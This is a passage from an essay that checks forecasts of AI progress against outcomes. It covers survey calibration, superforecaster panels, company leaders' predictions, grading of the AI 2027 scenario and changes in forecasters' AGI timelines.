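| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

(Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result after publication, so the last figure in that row may be out of date.)

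The intervals contained the answer about 77% of the time on average, very close to the intended 80%. People who volunteer an interval have probably thought about their uncertainty, so the rest of the group may have been less well calibrated. The clearest failure was on AI companies' revenue, which the forecasters underestimated by almost half, even though half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. The survey had given them a starting figure from August 2024 that was already too low, but even with the correct figure, a forecaster who expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19 billion.

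### Panels that expected slower progress

Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a 172-question tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to be settled. Four of these were about AI results that later occurred.

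| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four events were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 3 in 100,000, based on the superforecasters' figures. They weren't independent, because the same advances helped with all of them, but the chance of all four can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, which the superforecasters put at 2.3%. Based on the experts' figures, the chance of all four was between 0.2% and 8.6%. Both groups were too sure that progress would be slower, and the superforecasters were much surer than the experts.

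The same superforecasters expected machines to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across all the settled questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

Todd found a similar pattern in October 2026 when he scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's own formal forecasts began in August 2025, when he joined a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

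| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most people: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by spring |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
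| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most people: 4% | 5.7% |

Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel, but two of his forecasts still badly underestimated it. In three others, the outcome fell within his intervals. He may turn out to have been too optimistic about revenue, since his median forecast for all the leading companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

He blames his early misses partly on having to choose between two trends. Progress had sped up in 2024, and at the start of 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast a figure halfway between the two. The midpoint is a sensible central estimate for someone who can't tell which trend is right, but the range around it has to be wide enough to include both trends, since neither would produce the midpoint itself.

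Some forecasts missed mainly because they underestimated what AI could already do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert on the same panel expected AI to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems in 2026. Todd puts the score models had reached by the end of 2025 at almost four times that. People who check on AI once a year can be using year-old information when they make their forecasts.

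### A sudden slowdown in 2027

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel again in April and May 2026, when the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. According to its June report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours.

The same experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success was 2030. To grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the horizon would have to double every seven months, which was METR's long-run trend. To grow from 3.4 to eight hours by the end of 2030, it would have to double only every 39 months. So the experts expected the old trend to hold for eight months and growth then to become more than five times slower. That is possible, but a forecaster needs a reason to expect it. The superforecasters'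 median of 2028 implies a milder slowdown.

The panel also forecast AGI, which the survey defined as affordable AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which both groups gave an 80% chance. The experts' dates on that assumption were 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Allowing for the other 20% moves the point at which the overall chance reaches one half to about 2057:

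$$0.80 \times 0.625 = 0.50$$

(62.5% is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065.)

This forecast is wide, giving about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40% chance that it comes after 2065 or never. If it is wrong, its center is more likely to be at fault than its width. The center depends heavily on how the question is worded. In an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median date for AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but the median for AI that could do every occupation was 2116. AI that can do every task in an occupation can do the occupation, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents didn't have a settled view.

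### The date for a Millennium Prize problem

The largest miss in any survey concerned mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that their median was about 2054. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in November 2026, about 28 years earlier.

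We can't tell from a median how many of these researchers were overconfident. Someone who gave a median of 2054 and a 10% chance by 2027 had a median that was far too late, but had still allowed for what happened. A year later, a different panel of experts was more hopeful. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most bullish quarter of the panel gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially, by 2040, while the least bullish quarter gave 30%.

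Todd himself had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted such fast progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Aidan McLau, an enthusiast, erred in the other direction. *2025 in AI predictions*, a forum post that grades public forecasts, reports that he gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o" models would solve a Millennium problem during 2025. None did. Under the logarithmic rule, McLau's forecast receives a penalty of 0.92, compared with 2.66 for Todd's. McLau was wrong about the year, but he gave far more weight than Todd did to what was about to happen.

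### Dates that company leaders gave

Leaders of AI companies have made many near-term claims that failed. In 2024 Elon Musk said that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year". In 2025 he said superintelligence might arrive that year, and "if it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure". As of December 2026, it has not arrived. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, predicted in 2025 that within a year AI would probably do any job on a screen better, faster and more cheaply than a person. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025, a claim that AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as missed.

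The best-documented case is Dario Amodei's forecast in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of all code in three to six months (Fore, 2025, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*). Six months later, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* found the forecast far from true across the industry.

In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Greenblatt interpreted Amodei's forecast charitably by checking only Anthropic. After a little over seven months, AI was perhaps writing most of the company's code, and some teams had reached 90%. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, said AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). His figure was probably too high, since Naam gave a figure of more than 80% in May. According to a securities filing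 that Infobae covered in October, the share was above 90% in September.

The forecast came true for Anthropic between four months and a year late, but it failed for the industry as a whole. Anthropic's delay fits Todd's rule of thumb that what company leaders said would happen in six months has tended to take between six and 18. In January 2025, Amodei said powerful AI was two to three years away. If the same factor applied, it would arrive between the start of 2027 and the start of 2034, but nobody has shown that a correction for six-month forecasts works for longer ones.

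OpenAI says it met one of its dates. In October 2025 Altman said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, reports that the company announced success on schedule. OpenAI described a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is a real achievement, but OpenAI both defined the target and judged the result. Altman also said only that the goal was "plausible", much as Amodei said "possibly", so a miss would not have proved him wrong. OpenAI's next target is a full AI researcher by March 2028.

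### How *AI 2027* compares with events

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, made much more detailed claims. The scenario describes AI taking over coding and then research during 2027, with figures for benchmarks, revenue and computing power along the way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, an event the scenario placed 12 months after publication would take about 18 months to arrive. By July, with more data, they put the pace nearer 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%.

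Some of the scenario's specific predictions were too high and others too low. It predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Todd reports that by September 2026 Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, while the scenario had predicted $38 billion for the largest company. Coding time horizons advanced at 66% of the pace on the scenario's published chart, but the chart contained an error. They advanced at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the underlying model at the scenario's speed.

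The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how the grades are averaged. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised February's estimated pace from 65% to 75%, though they considered that a worse measure. If the pace stays at 65%, the events the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. At 75%, they would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. In either case the scenario would be late, but much closer than most panels were on mathematics or revenue.

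A scenario has no range, so this exercise can test only its central forecast. The authors chose 2027 because they considered it the most likely year, not because it was their median. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the scenario came out, so he expected events to run somewhat behind it.

### Kokotajlo's moving median

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* tracks Kokotajlo's median date for AGI since 2018. His earliest medians are rough because the group inferred them from the probabilities he gave for 2040. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* in April 2026.

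| When he gave it | Median |
|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 |
| November 2020 | 2030 |
| December 2022 | 2027 |
| April 2025 | 2028 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 |

Between April 2025 and January 2026, his median forecast for AGI moved back by about two and a half years. Only nine months had passed, so he thought AGI was further away in January than he had in April. Several newspapers reported the January figure as a retreat from 2027, which made the change look bigger than it was because they were comparing his old most likely year with his new median.

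Other forecasters' timelines moved with his. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* compares people who had given at least two dated forecasts. During 2025, Amodei, Wildeford and the Metaculus community all moved their forecasts later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. These people were reacting to the same models and often to one another, so their agreement on direction is weaker evidence than it seems.

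Kokotajlo's April revision came partly from measurements, including a shorter estimate of how long time horizons take to double, and partly from a lower target. He had thought AI would need an 80% time horizon of three years before a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he cut that to one year. If time horizons double every four months, that cut alone moves the date about six months earlier. Nobody knows the right target, so judgment alone can move dates like his a long way.

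### Honesty or overconfidence?

A forecaster who never revises is ignoring evidence, so revisions are not a fault in themselves. They are a bad sign if they swing back and forth by more than the evidence warrants. Probability theory offers a rough test. Take someone's successive probabilities for one event, square each change and add up the squares. For a forecaster who reacts correctly to evidence, the total should on average be no more than

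$$p\,(1-p)$$

where p is the first probability. Someone who starts at 20% should average 0.16 or less. If they go to 50%, back to 20% and up to 50% again, the total is 0.27, which suggests overreaction.

Kokotajlo's median of 2028 in April 2025 implies about a 50% chance of AGI by the end of that year. In early 2026 he gave 28%, and by November he was above 50% for something at least as demanding. If that means 60%, the total is

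$$(0.50 - 0.28)^2 + (0.60 - 0.28)^2 \approx 0.15$$

which is below the limit of 0.25. His reversals look dramatic as dates, but they are no larger than a well-calibrated person's could be. One person's record is a weak test, though, and his milestones weren't identical.

His earlier record is harder to defend. He moved his median from 2070 to 2030 in about two years, so either he learned something very important or one of the two forecasts was poorly founded. Lifland's median moved from 2060 to 2032 between 2021 and the end of 2024. Both men were moving toward what later happened, but their early ranges may have been too narrow to include their later medians.

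### The under-4% miss

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project became more confident in its forecasts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made three estimates of when AI would replace a company's programmers, one based on time horizons, one on how much AI speeds up coding, and one on revenue. Lifland and his colleagues called the similarity of the three dates a somewhat encouraging sign, though they were still very uncertain.

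Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic led Lifland and colleagues to estimate the acceleration due to AI at 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4%.

Even perfectly calibrated forecasters see some of their 4% events happen. But how much AI speeds up research is central to the model's purpose, not a minor detail picked out afterward from hundreds of predictions. If METR's estimate is right, the model's range was too narrow, the three methods agreed partly because they shared a flaw, and the people best known for expecting fast progress underestimated its speed.

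The estimate might also be wrong. Suppose METR's findings were ten times as likely if the acceleration really was 1.7 or more as they were if it was lower. Someone who had trusted the August model's 4% should then have moved to

$$\frac{0.04 \times 10}{0.04 \times 10 + 0.96} \approx 29\%$$

and still have thought a lower figure more likely. Lifland and colleagues accepted the 1.7 and went looking for what was wrong with the model instead. They may be right to, but it means they no longer trusted the range they had published in August.

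The August forecasts also show how much people with the same evidence and model can differ on how wide their intervals should be. These are the authors' 80% intervals for when there will be AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, assuming development goes as fast as it can.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
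| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's interval is a little over three years wide, and Lifland's is 43 years wide. Kokotajlo will deserve more credit if the milestone comes in 2028, because he gave that year a much higher probability, but a 2035 date would fall outside his interval and inside Lifland's.

### Who chooses the questions

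The AI Forecast Ledger had graded five public forecasts by August 2026 and found one right, while Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Both findings can be correct because they draw on different forecasts. The ledger collects what it calls the loudest predictions, and dull predictions for the next year rarely get attention. Todd relied mostly on panels, which ask every member the same question, including people who expect little to happen. *2025 in AI predictions* also found mostly overestimates and warns of the same selection bias.

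The ledger's one success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Paul Christiano that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One of its failures was Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of US radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. The ledger contains so few forecasts that adding or dropping one changes the success rate substantially.

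Choosing questions that are easy to settle also favors people who expect fast progress, because developers can more easily train models on tasks whose results are easy to check. Most of the panels' large errors were about benchmarks, mathematics and revenue. The cautious forecasters did well on slower-moving questions. Todd notes that most of them expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Marcus correctly predicted that no AI system would complete more than four of a set of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2025.

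In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra listed a deliberate mix of tasks, five that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and five harder ones to which she gave about 20%. She scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Of the easier five, AI had beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem in that year's Olympiad, and could probably make a simple two-hour game. It wasn't clear whether AI could organize a child's birthday party, and nobody had found a coherent four-minute film made from a one-paragraph prompt. Of the harder five, AI had arguably done one, producing mathematics good enough for a top journal, but it was nowhere near being able to plan a wedding.

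A perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones to be done by December, so Cotra was doing well with four months to go. Yet she felt that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% sooner than she had predicted. Her central estimates were somewhat late, but she had given earlier dates enough probability. She also warned that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

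### From 18 months to 2050

People who forecast AI well over a year or two don't agree about when human-level AI will arrive. In Epoch AI's survey, those who expected machines to outdo all human workers by 2030 scored slightly lower on benchmark questions than those who expected it later, but chance could easily explain the difference. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the settled questions was almost uncorrelated with people's views on long-term risks.

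This makes sense if the camps disagree about what benchmarks mean rather than how fast scores will rise. Epoch AI gives Lifland and Erdil as examples. Two people could expect the same FrontierMath score and still predict human-level AI decades apart, because they disagree about how close a high score is to human-level ability. If they forecast the score correctly, that wouldn't show whose date is right.

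The absence of AGI so far is also weak evidence about which forecasters have been overconfident. Suppose that in early 2025 one forecaster gave AGI a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and another gave it 1%. Someone who trusted them equally at the time should now favor the more skeptical one by only 54% to 46%.

Superforecasters gave low probabilities to all four AI results in the 2022 tournament. Because these misses were all in the same direction, their other low probabilities for AI deserve less trust. For example, they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9%. A yes from Bostrom would be nine times as likely on the experts' forecast as on the superforecasters'. A no would be only 1.09 times as likely on the superforecasters' forecast as on the experts', so it would barely change the two groups' relative credibility.
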